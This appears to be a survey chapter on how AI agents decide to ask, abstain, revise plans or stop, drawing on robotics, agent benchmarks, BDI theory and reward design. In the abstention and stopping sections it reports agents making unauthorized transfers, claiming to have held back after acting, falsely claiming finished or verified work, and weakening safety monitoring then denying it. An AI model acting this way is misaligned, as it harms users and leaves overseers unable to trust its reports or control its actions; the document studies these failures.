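In one multi-step test, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their probabilities reached a set total, needed help at 72% of steps for equally good plans. Guaranteeing a success rate can require this much help when instructions are so incomplete.

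### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration examples. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another, or in the same kitchen after the owner buys new equipment, which is a serious limitation in open-ended environments. The person must also answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen test, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

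The guarantee is also "marginal", meaning that it holds on average across scenarios, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A robot that is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones meets a target of 85% if a fifth of its cases are unusual. The guarantee also treats all errors equally, so putting a cup on the wrong shelf counts as much toward the permitted 15% as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. By the first calculation in this section, the robot should be far surer about the bowl. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures differ in severity.

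Later work tries to reduce the number of questions or make better use of them. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that a conformal planner needs help at fewer steps. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop the assumption that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. Their robot generates ten candidate motions and predicts the result of each. A model describes these results in words and picks the one that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If only one motion passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks a person to take the controls and correct the motion, and later trains on the correction.

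An overconfident model would undermine this. Suppose a user tells the robot to put a block in the hole on their dominant-hand side, and all ten motions it generates use the right-hand hole. A model asked to pick one tends to accept the right-hand hole, overlooking that the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues make the model first list what the user could mean, with a probability for each meaning, and only then judge the motions. Prompting the model to reason step by step instead could make the robot ask for clarification nearly every time.

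In two tasks with a real robot arm, a person had to intervene in 5 to 6% of steps with the new method. The rate was 6 to 10% when the person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 to 26% when the robot called for help because several versions of its controller disagreed. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because it counts a whole question as a single step. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials. The guarantee still needs calibration examples from the same source and now also depends on accurate descriptions of what each motion would do.

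### Asking, declining, handing over and trying

Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, but the agent has a reason not to proceed immediately. The right response depends on what is missing.

- It can ask, for example whether an aisle seat would do. It keeps the task, and the question is useful if the user knows something it doesn't.
- It can decline, which ends the task. This makes sense when no answer would make the action acceptable, as when the booking belongs to a stranger.
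- It can hand over to someone with more skill or authority, such as the airline's staff. The agent may know exactly what the user wants and still be unable to do it, like the robot that asks a person to take the controls.
- It can take a reversible trial step, such as placing a free hold on the new seat while keeping the old booking.

Trying an action in a reversible form can be better than checking it first. In the earlier example, the action is right with probability 0.95, gains 10 points if right and loses 100 if wrong. If the agent can first try a version that loses only 2 points when it has to be undone, trying is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4, compared with 8.5 for checking first. This works only if the mistake shows up while the agent can still undo it. For example, an agent can't unsend an email once someone has read it, but it can send itself a copy first.

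### Testing both halves of the decision

An agent that refuses everything would get full marks on a test containing only requests it should refuse. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using pairs of tasks that share a simulated environment and differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version and abstain in the other, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. The detail that calls for abstaining may be missing information, a contradiction, a broken tool or a risk that appears only once work has begun.

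An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts gets only one version of each pair right, so it scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts with probability $p$ regardless of the task passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 environments. Each of the agent's tools looks something up, verifies something or changes the environment. In about half the pairs, the user wants a change, such as a payment or a cancellation. In these pairs, the agent must make the critical change if it should act, and if it should abstain, it must not make the change and must say that it is declining or asking. A program checks the record of its actions, and a language model judges its final message. In the other pairs, the user wants only information, and the language model alone judges the result.

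Of the 17 models tested, the best got both versions right on 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026, so the scores don't cover later models. Extrapolating to those would be risky, because newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were worse. A few of the test pairs may also be faulty, because language models wrote them all. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged 94 to 98 of them well designed.

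The two best models are tied, but which one is better for a given job depends on how often its tasks call for abstention and how much a wrong action loses. Suppose a correct action gains 10 points, a wrong one loses $L$, and every failure to abstain is a wrong action. If half of all tasks call for abstention, as in the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 is better when $L$ is above about 10. If only one task in twenty does, which is probably closer to ordinary use, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better until $L$ reaches nearly 200. Real losses would be smaller than this assumes, because not every failure to abstain does harm. In 18% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no critical action but neither said it was declining nor asked for clarification.

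### No more careful when the action is real

The calculation at the start of this section implies that an agent should be more cautious about changing something than about writing a report, but the models showed no sign of this. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that asked for a change and 61.8% of those that asked for information. The judge classed 63% of final messages as refusals in the first group and 62% in the second, and seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task involved a change. The two groups contain different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

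The flight example comes from this benchmark. Seven models cancelled the user's flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveler with no booking. The contradiction was in the instructions, so the models could have caught it before cancelling. Even if it had not been, they could have looked for a new seat first without changing anything. Cancelling first gained nothing and gave up the option of keeping the old booking.

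Other agents noticed a problem and carried on. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a payment was missing, then sent an unauthorized $500 transfer. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In tasks where the reason to abstain emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent that reason. More observation would not have prevented these failures, because the agents had the evidence and did not act on it. The agents that judged a source useless and kept searching it failed in a similar way.

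In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action or delivered the report but claimed to have held back. This result is rare but the most dangerous, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to look for damage. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

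*What Benchmarks Don't Measure* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces such behavior to "compliance bias", a tendency to proceed without the information, evidence or authorization that safe action requires. It argues that agents acquire this bias because training rewards and benchmark scores both treat proceeding as the correct default. This would explain why the models in AgentAbstain did so much better when they should have acted than when they should have abstained, though that gap doesn't show where the tendency came from.

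## Keeping or dropping a plan after acting on it

An agent that has committed to a plan still has to decide whether to continue with it. Suppose a coding agent can fix a program by either of two methods. Each takes ten steps, and switching to the other method means starting again. The agent compares the methods before every step, but its estimates are so noisy that each method is equally likely to look better. It finishes only when the same method has looked better ten times in a row, which takes 1,023 steps on average. If it chose one method and kept to it, it would finish in ten. But an agent that never reconsiders will also continue when the work is no longer needed, such as when the program's owner has deleted it.

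*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the same dilemma for a system that decides the order in which aircraft land while the wind keeps changing. If the system recalculates the order after every change, the wind may change again during the calculation, and the system has less time to direct the aircraft. If it follows its first order to the end, the planned landing times may become impossible to meet.

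### Intentions as settled choices

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) argued that people manage this by forming intentions, which are parts of partial plans that shape their later reasoning. Someone who merely wants to attend a meeting may still be weighing it against other uses of the afternoon, but someone who intends to attend has settled that question and can work out how to get there, ignoring options that would conflict with attending. The plan can leave details such as the route open until the person knows more.

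*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. A filter discards new options that conflict with the agent's plans, unless they meet a condition for overriding it. The agent compares any option that overrides the filter with its current plan, and may still keep the plan. The filter saves computation only if it uses much less than the comparison does.

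Their example is Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer screen and brings a replacement picture tube. If Rosie arrives and finds that someone has turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because turning a knob is far easier than replacing the tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, a long comparison may show that repair is slightly better, but Rosie could have replaced the tube and moved on in the meantime. An agent can therefore be right to ignore an option it would have preferred after thinking about it.

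No filter can get every case right. A filter that let through only the options worth switching to would leave the agent with nothing to deliberate about. The designer can only choose a filter that works well on the whole for the kinds of problems the agent meets.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three commitment strategies by when an agent gives up an intention:

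- A *blindly committed* agent keeps it until it believes it has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent also gives it up when it no longer believes that achieving it is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps it until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a particular restaurant. If the restaurant closes down, the blind agent keeps trying to book, and the other two stop. (The open-minded agent stops because, in this theory, an agent can't have a goal it believes is unachievable.) If the user decides to eat at home, only the open-minded agent stops.

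An agent can also combine strategies, like the agent Rao and Georgeff describe that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It would drop the booking if the user's plans changed, but as long as the user wanted the table and phoning might still work, it would not consider whether booking online was better.

They assume in their logic that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this, even if it is wrong.

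### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

These strategies settle what should end a commitment but not how often the agent should check. Suppose reconsidering takes as long as $p$ moves, and each move brings a small probability $\lambda$ that the goal has disappeared. An agent that reconsiders every $k$ moves spends $p/k$ moves' worth of time on it per move, and discovers a dead goal about $k/2$ moves late. Its total loss per move is roughly

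$$\frac{p}{k} + \frac{\lambda k}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when } k = \sqrt{2p/\lambda}.$$

If reconsidering takes as long as two moves and the goal has a 1% chance of disappearing on each move, the agent should reconsider every 20 moves. If that chance rises to 4%, or if reconsidering instead takes the time of half a move, it should reconsider every 10.

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation called Tileworld to study when an agent should keep or drop a plan. An agent moves around a grid, steering past obstacles and pushing tiles into holes to earn points. New holes appear as it works, so it may have to choose between the hole it is heading for and a better one.

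Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare different schedules for reconsidering. A "cautious" agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, a "bold" one only after completing its current intention, and others after a fixed number of ticks. As Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, summarizes the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time on planning again. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. (Cariani would rather call the bold agents stubborn, since changing one's plans can also be bold.)

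In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and build stockpiles of tiles. The experiment ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. As the world changed faster, the most committed agent's advantage first grew, because there were more new options to ignore and less time to think about them. It then shrank, because missing a good opportunity mattered more.

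In this version, unlike the simpler one, the cautious agent never performed best. One plausible reason is that the richer world gave agents more to consider, so reconsidering took longer. Pollack's committed agents could also interrupt a plan for an important enough option, while the original bold agents always finished their current plan first.

### Switching costs and sunk costs

An agent can be right to continue with a plan that it would no longer choose if it were starting over. Suppose it has spent 30 steps rewriting part of a program and needs 10 more. It then finds another approach that takes 12 steps from start to finish. The new approach would have been much better at the beginning, but finishing the rewrite is now quicker.

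The 30 steps are a sunk cost. The agent can't recover them whatever it does next, so they shouldn't affect its choice. A switching cost is one that it incurs only if it changes plans. Suppose the rewrite turns out to need 20 more steps, while the other approach would take 12 once the agent had undone its changes. If undoing them takes 5 steps, switching takes 17 in total, and the agent should switch. If undoing them takes 10, switching takes 22, and it should continue the rewrite.

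Past effort can still be evidence of how much work remains. If the agent expected the whole rewrite to take 15 steps and has already taken 30, its estimate of how many remain is probably also too low.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, analyzes what an agent should do when something breaks part of its plan. Repairing the plan is better than making a new one when

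$$(c_P - c_R) - \Delta + \sigma\,(D_P - D_R) > 0.$$

Here $c_P$ and $c_R$ are the costs of replanning and repairing, $\Delta$ is how much better the new plan would be, and $D_P$ and $D_R$ are the numbers of changes each would make to the old plan. The "stability price" $\sigma$ is the burden each change places on people or other agents who rely on the plan. The agent should abandon the goal if replanning and repairing are both worth less than the alternative, such as handing the task to a person.

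Suppose an airline cancels one flight of a group trip. Replanning loses the agent 2 points and repairing loses it 1, but a new plan would be 3 points better. Replanning changes eight bookings and repairing changes two. The left side of the formula is 1 − 3 + 6σ, so the agent should repair the old plan if σ, the burden on the travelers of each changed booking, is more than a third of a point.

The more steps depend on the one that failed, the stronger the case for replanning. In a plan of 20 steps that each depend on the one before, a failure at a random step leaves an average of 10.5 steps to recheck, including the failed one. If the plan is instead four independent chains of five steps, the average is 3.

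Tewari concludes that if replanning required no resources, a new plan could reuse whatever still worked in the old one, so the only reason to keep the old plan would be that others rely on it. This assumes that replanning finds the best available plan, and a language model may not find it. Tewari checked the mathematics with simulations, but the formula still needs testing on real agents.

### What should reopen a choice

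A useful warning sign is easy to check and likely to change the decision. The simplest is that something the plan depends on has failed, like the cancelled flight. Even then, the agent should examine the damage closely only if doing so could change whether it repairs or replaces the plan.

A new option can also be a reason to think again. Pollack and Ringuette's agent reconsidered when a new hole was worth enough more points than its current target. Cariani objects that points aren't always the right measure, but that judging every new option's overall value would take about as much thought as deliberation itself. Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider when an option is sufficiently better in a respect it can check with almost no effort. For example, a traveler who has booked a trip might reconsider on seeing a fare at half the price. The cheaper flight may have a terrible connection,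 so the traveler compares the two before deciding whether to switch.

The agent can also check whether its current approach is paying off as expected. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2022), in *When Should Agents Explore?*, used this to decide when a game-playing agent should switch from exploiting to exploring. The agent regularly estimates the total reward still to come. After $k$ steps, it compares its earlier estimate with what has happened since:

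$$D = \big|\,V(s_{t-k}) - G - \gamma^k V(s_t)\,\big|,$$

where $V(s_{t-k})$ is the earlier estimate, $G$ the reward received since then, $V(s_t)$ the current estimate and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. Ignoring the discount, suppose the agent expected 10 points, has received 2 and now expects 5 more. The gap is 3 points. A large gap suggests that the agent doesn't understand its situation well, so it explores for a while before returning to the actions it thinks best. The threshold adjusts itself to recent gaps, since 3 points may be a lot in one game and very little in another.

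Pîslar and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games, with three runs per game. Agents that used this signal to switch modes within a game did better overall than agents that decided at random at each step whether to explore, or that kept one mode for a whole game. A closer look at two of the games, Frostbite and Gravitar, found that agents that explored 10% of the time learned more when the gap triggered exploration than when they explored at regular intervals. These results are old and come from a few games, and the agents were exploring to improve over a long training process. Still, the results show that the timing of exploration can matter as well as the amount.

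### One failed combination

A single failure is usually a poor reason to rule out everything similar. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules, which they had to discover by playing each game five or ten times. In one game, GemForge, players combine ingredients and gems to make more valuable gems. An agent running Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between attempts, fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. EvoTest's instructions for the fifth attempt then banned fusing any second- or third-tier gems, including combinations the agent had never tried.

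One failure is much weaker evidence than that. If the agent had initially considered every success rate for fusions equally likely, it should still have given the next fusion a one-in-three chance of success. The ban also prevented the agent from finding out that it was wrong. But the ban didn't cause the agent's lack of progress. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in its five attempts, so its score had leveled off before the ban.

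Opus 5 made a similar mistake in another harness. After a failed fusion, it adopted the rule "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points.

Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events behind it so that the agent can revise the rule later. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of past attempts worked better than five other methods. With Opus 5, however, EvoTest scored higher than keeping the full record did, so summarizing experience doesn't always do harm.

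The best human players scored slightly higher than the best agent. In the table, 100 is the highest score known or estimated to be possible.

| Player | Best score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Average human participant | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The comparison of best scores gives the humans an advantage because Li and colleagues used each game's top scorer from 21 to 30 participants, while the agents' figures average the best scores from three trials. Opus 5.5 might also have done better in Claude Code, where the older Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than in OpenCode.

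Li and colleagues think the best humans reached higher scores because they varied their strategies more. In games that stayed the same between attempts, they compared the top three players with agents running Opus 5 under six different methods. The humans repeated less of their previous action sequence (average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the agents). After a drop in score, the humans set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. But the 33% comes from only 39 drops, and the players were chosen for their high scores, which favors people who set new records.

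### Whether language-model agents revise failing plans

Recent studies find that language-model agents often persist with tasks they can't complete. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four models attempted planning problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions. They rarely recognized impossible problems, even though the researchers had told them some might be, and wasted resources trying to solve them. They often didn't inspect the situation before acting, even when they could. Their persistence resembles blind commitment, although a single-minded agent would also persist if it didn't notice that its goal was impossible.

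Agents also depart from their plans without a good reason. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents kept the structure of their announced plan in only 22 to 45% of runs on three benchmarks. Software that enforced the structure raised success from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. If most of the departures had been sensible revisions, enforcing the plan should have lowered success. The software may also have helped in other ways, since it used a different procedure for each type of plan.

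Deliberately revising a plan can work well once an agent has seen more of its environment. According to *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents improved substantially after one round of replanning. They completed more of the steps in their new plans, although these plans were less like the ones people wrote.

Agents can also reduce the need for revision by committing to fewer steps at a time. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) compared agents that planned all the way to the goal, filling in unknown facts with guesses, with agents that planned only as far as they could see. In one task, the agents had to reach a coin in a building with an unknown layout. Both kinds succeeded about equally often. The agents that planned to the goal had many more failed attempts, but they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they received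 useful statistics about the layout.

The long planners treated those statistics almost as facts. A plan that relies on four connections between rooms, each with an 83% chance of existing, has a 47% chance of being right if the connections are independent. Guessing can still be worthwhile in the coin task because a failed move wastes little. Huang and colleagues recommend long plans for familiar, low-stakes settings and short ones for unfamiliar settings where mistakes are serious.

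## Putting the stopping rule in the prompt, the training or the surrounding software

A designer can write a stopping rule into an agent's prompt, train the model to follow one, or have the surrounding software enforce one whatever the model does. Suppose an agent has to report a company's total sales for the first quarter of this year, and each month has its own report. The agent finds the January and February figures, but its third search returns last year's March report. It now has three figures to add up, but the total would be wrong, so it should search again. Whether it does depends on where its stopping rule is.

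### Instructions in the prompt

Suppose the prompt tells the agent to stop once it has a figure for each month, and to make at most six searches. If the agent detects that a figure is from the wrong year, the instruction requires it to keep searching. Otherwise, it treats the condition as met and reports a wrong total with three searches left.

A rule in a prompt can refer to anything the model can understand, including conditions that are hard to program, such as whether two reports contradict each other. It is also the easiest kind to change. If searches become more expensive, the designer can lower the search limit from six to four. But the model may not respond as intended. When Zhang and colleagues stated a budget, for example, small models waited for the deadline instead of judging the evidence.

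Whatever its prompt, an agent needs a way to signal that it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how common toolkits for building agents handle this. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run ends when the model produces text of the required type without calling a tool. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has a similar rule, plus an optional cap on the number of turns. Hugging Face's smolagents and Google's ADK give the model a special tool to call when it is done. In all four, the model normally decides when to stop, and the software only recognizes the decision. Under the OpenAI and Anthropic rules, an agent could end its run by accident if it wrote that it would look for the March report next but didn't call the search tool.

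Agents often call the finishing tool too soon. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long patient-advocacy tasks, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them, the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. The agents had nearly always started the work, since only 3% of the early finishes contained no operation at all. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the work was complete, 233 were wrong.

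Giving the agent a separate stage for checking its work may not be enough. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks, from idea to written report. The runs averaged 92.3 steps, and in each one the agent did a final review of its own report. But the researchers traced the failures they found to a common weakness in which agents did not reliably compare what they had written with what they had found, or revise it when the two disagreed. The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations, including one with Claude Opus 4.8. A language-model judge labeled most of the failures. It agreed fairly well with human experts, but failures of self-assessment were among the harder ones to label.

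### Letting the model choose between paths

A prompt can also give the model a narrower decision than when to finish. In *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025), a model decided at each step whether to continue with its current approach or try another. One of the tasks was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine numbers into a target.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26. The model scores the possible first moves, makes the highest-scoring one, say 5 × 7 = 35, and stores the others with their scores. In response to a second prompt, the model then decides whether to continue from there or explore another move. The remaining numbers are 3 and 35, which can't make 26, so the model should choose to explore. The software takes the best stored move, perhaps 3 × 7 = 21, and adding 5 gives 26.

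Three fixed search methods served as baselines. Breadth-first search kept the five most promising positions at each depth, and best-first search always expanded the position with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search used a constant, set in advance, to balance high scores against trying neglected branches. With GPT-4o, raising that constant from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered a combined win-rate score from 7.20 to 5.39. The loss came from small Sudoku puzzles, while results on Countdown hardly changed, so a setting that works for one task can be poor for another.

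In tests with GPT-4o and o3-mini, both now old, the model-guided method, without any tuning, did better than the fixed ones on the harder puzzles. It also used computation more efficiently, especially with the stronger model, and gained more from a larger budget. This is good evidence that a model can decide when to abandon a path in puzzles where it can see the whole position, but weaker evidence about stopping altogether, because a run ended only when the model solved the puzzle or ran out of moves or tokens. The model also decided whether to explore based only on the position and the available moves, so a higher price per token would not have changed its answer.

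### How a reward creates a stopping rule

With reinforcement learning, a model can learn when to stop without anyone writing a stopping rule. It tries stopping at different points, and the designer influences what it learns by choosing what to reward.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and more searches make a correct answer more likely. The last three columns show the average reward for three different penalties per search.

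| Searches | Chance of being right | Free | 0.08 points each | 0.25 points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.86 | 0.54 | −0.14 |

Without a penalty for searching, the model gains nothing by stopping before the limit. With a penalty of 0.08 points per search, it should stop after two searches on average, and at 0.25 points it shouldn't search at all. A trained model can do better than any row of the table because it can learn to search more when its results look poor.

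If a run that ends without an answer scores zero and searches carry no penalty, the model learns to answer before the limit but gains nothing by answering much earlier. If a wrong answer also scores zero, a guess never scores lower than declining, so the model learns to guess. To make declining worthwhile, the designer has to penalize wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

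In the sales example, a model trained this way might have learned that three searches are usually enough for a quarterly total, and stop without noticing that its March figure is from last year. It will learn to check the year only if such mix-ups are common enough in training to make checking worthwhile. A change in price is also harder to handle with training than with a prompt. The designer has to retrain the model, or include the price in its input and vary it during training. Even then the model may ignore the price, as both the untuned and the trained coding models did in the Calibrate-Then-Act experiments.

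### Paying for each search

In *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained models with a reward equal to the accuracy of the answer multiplied by a factor that penalized searching. The questions came from Natural Questions, where most need only one fact, and from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model must combine several.

With a mild penalty, the model searched exactly once on 99.8% of the Natural Questions, so it had not learned which questions it could answer without searching. With the strictest penalty, it answered 36% of them from memory, and its overall accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points below that of a comparable model that always searched. Its answers from memory were right 57% of the time, about as often as its answers after one search, so it had learned to search mainly when a search was needed.

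Penalizing searches didn't have to reduce accuracy on the harder questions either. Search-R1, trained without a penalty, averaged three searches on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The model trained with the strictest penalty averaged 1.10 on HotpotQA and 1.64 on 2WikiMultihopQA, with similar accuracy.

This training also taught the model when to decline. Gul and colleagues removed the search tool and counted any attempt to search as a refusal to answer. On Natural Questions, the strictly trained model declined 85% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory and about 19% of those it could. A model trained specifically to decline did slightly better, at 85% and 13%, but its developers first had to work out which questions it could answer from memory, a step that penalizing each search doesn't require.

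The results depended heavily on a step before reinforcement learning, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples with different numbers of searches. When they skipped this step, the strictest penalty made the model stop searching on the two harder sets, so it couldn't learn that searching would have helped. Its accuracy fell to 27% on HotpotQA and 10% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with about 53% and 46% with the extra step.

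Training could also make models ask for help too often. When the researchers replaced the search tool with a helper that always gave the correct answer, every model they trained learned to ask for help on every question, even under the strictest penalty. The models would have earned more reward by answering the questions they knew from memory, but always asking was an easy strategy to find and they never moved beyond it. An unreliable search tool gave them more reason to learn which questions they could answer themselves. A trained rule may also work only on the kind of question used to train it. The model trained on 2WikiMultihopQA, where every question needs two facts, did fairly well on HotpotQA but failed on questions that need only one fact.

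### Training a model to explore and stop

When a problem has a clear set of possible answers, a designer can train a model on the best-arm problem described earlier, with stopping as one of its actions. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) does this with transformers, the kind of network behind language models, but trains them only on search problems. One network estimates the probability of each possible answer from the observations so far, and another chooses the next observation or stops.

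Each observation subtracts 1 point. Stopping earns

$$\lambda \max_H P(H \mid D),$$

where $D$ is what the model has observed, $H$ is a possible answer and $\lambda$ sets how many points certainty is worth. Suppose the model is 80% sure, and one more observation would raise that to 88% on average. If $\lambda$ is 20, stopping now earns 16 points and stopping after one more observation earns 17.6 − 1 = 16.6, so the model should continue. If $\lambda$ is 10, the figures are 8 and 7.8, and it should stop.

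The designer sets a target accuracy instead of $\lambda$, and the training software adjusts $\lambda$ to meet it. If the model is right more often than the target during training, the software lowers $\lambda$ and the model learns to stop sooner. If the model is wrong too often, the software raises $\lambda$. The model also learns about stopping from runs in which it continued, because the software can calculate the reward the model would have received for stopping at any point in a recorded run. That reward depends only on the model's confidence at that point.

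In one task, the model had to find a hidden number and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With 256 possibilities, it found the number in all 100 test cases, using 6.6 guesses on average and never more than eight. Binary search has the same worst case, though the model had not been given that method.

In noisy bandit problems with a target accuracy of 90%, the model needed fewer samples than two standard algorithms. The standard algorithms were right more often, but only because their stopping rules are more cautious than the target requires. A simpler version used the same probability estimates but chose observations greedily and stopped at a confidence threshold. It sometimes took very long and missed the target when there were many options, so it helped to learn which observations to make as well as when to stop.

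The trained model could also exploit a pattern that standard algorithms don't use. In some bandit problems, one option was never the best, but its reward indicated which option was. The model learned to test that option and needed close to the theoretical minimum number of samples. It can learn such shortcuts only if the training problems contain them. Its accuracy and stopping times changed little when the test problems differed moderately from the training problems, but the researchers didn't test it on real-world tasks.

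### Limits and repetition detectors

A harness can count steps, money and repeated calls exactly, which language models do unreliably. In the coding-agent paper *Knowing When to Stop* (not the paper on Wald's test), a run ends after 80 steps or three consecutive replies without a tool call. Such limits are easy to adjust when prices change, and they guarantee that a run ends. But a step limit wouldn't affect the agent with the wrong March report, because that agent stops on its own after three searches. Nor would a step limit have prevented any of the 744 early finishes in *BABA-Bench*.

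A hard limit can end a run before the agent has said whether it thinks it succeeded. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control robots by writing code, GPT-6 Astra ended 72 of 75 attempts itself. Claude Opus 5 ended 63 in one harness and 54 in another. The harness may have affected how often the model gave a verdict, although chance could explain part of the difference.

A repetition detector might step in when an agent makes the same call three times. This catches simple loops but misses repeated queries that differ by a word, and it can interrupt an agent that is sensibly checking whether a long job has finished. When the detector steps in, the harness should have the agent try another source, if one is available, before ending the run. The five-result limit that Zhang and colleagues enforced can adapt better than a plain step limit because it depends on the agent's judgment of each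 result.

A more ambitious harness could use a critic, a model that predicts during the run whether the agent will fail. Accurate predictions may still not raise the success rate. Suppose 60 of 100 runs would succeed, and a critic flags 30 of the 40 that would fail and 12 of the 60 that would succeed. Its predictions are correct for 78 of the 100 runs. If interrupting the agent rescues a fifth of the flagged failures and ruins half of the flagged successes, six runs are saved and six are lost, so the success rate stays at 60%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) notes that choosing among finished runs gives more reliable gains because it doesn't disrupt the agent's work.

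### Checking a claim to be finished

Another approach is to check the work only after the agent declares it done. Half-finished work fails many tests just because it is unfinished, so a failed test is more informative at the end. If the harness runs the check on a copy of the agent's files, the check can't damage the work.

*StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host cities of three AI conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, or 21 cells in total. The agent claimed to be done after filling eight. A checking module inspected the spreadsheet, rejected the claim, and accepted it only when all 21 cities were there. This is a single case, but it shows why the check has to cover the whole task, since the eight cells the agent had filled might all have been correct.

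Deciding what to check the work against is difficult. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that an agent running Kimi K3 failed in Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. The agent wrote 35 closing reports on these tasks stating that it had verified every requirement. In three cases it had seen a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as a faulty test. None of the harnesses in the study included information on how the work would be judged, so the agent had to make up its own test. If an agent misunderstands a task, its test is likely to contain the same misunderstanding.

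### Requiring a certificate

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, avoids this by having someone other than the agent list the requirements in advance. To finish, the agent has to submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to recorded tool results and names the calculation it used. A program without a language model then checks that:

- every required part of the answer is present
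- each cited result exists, came from a successful call, and concerns the right subject and dates
- repeating the calculation gives the same answer

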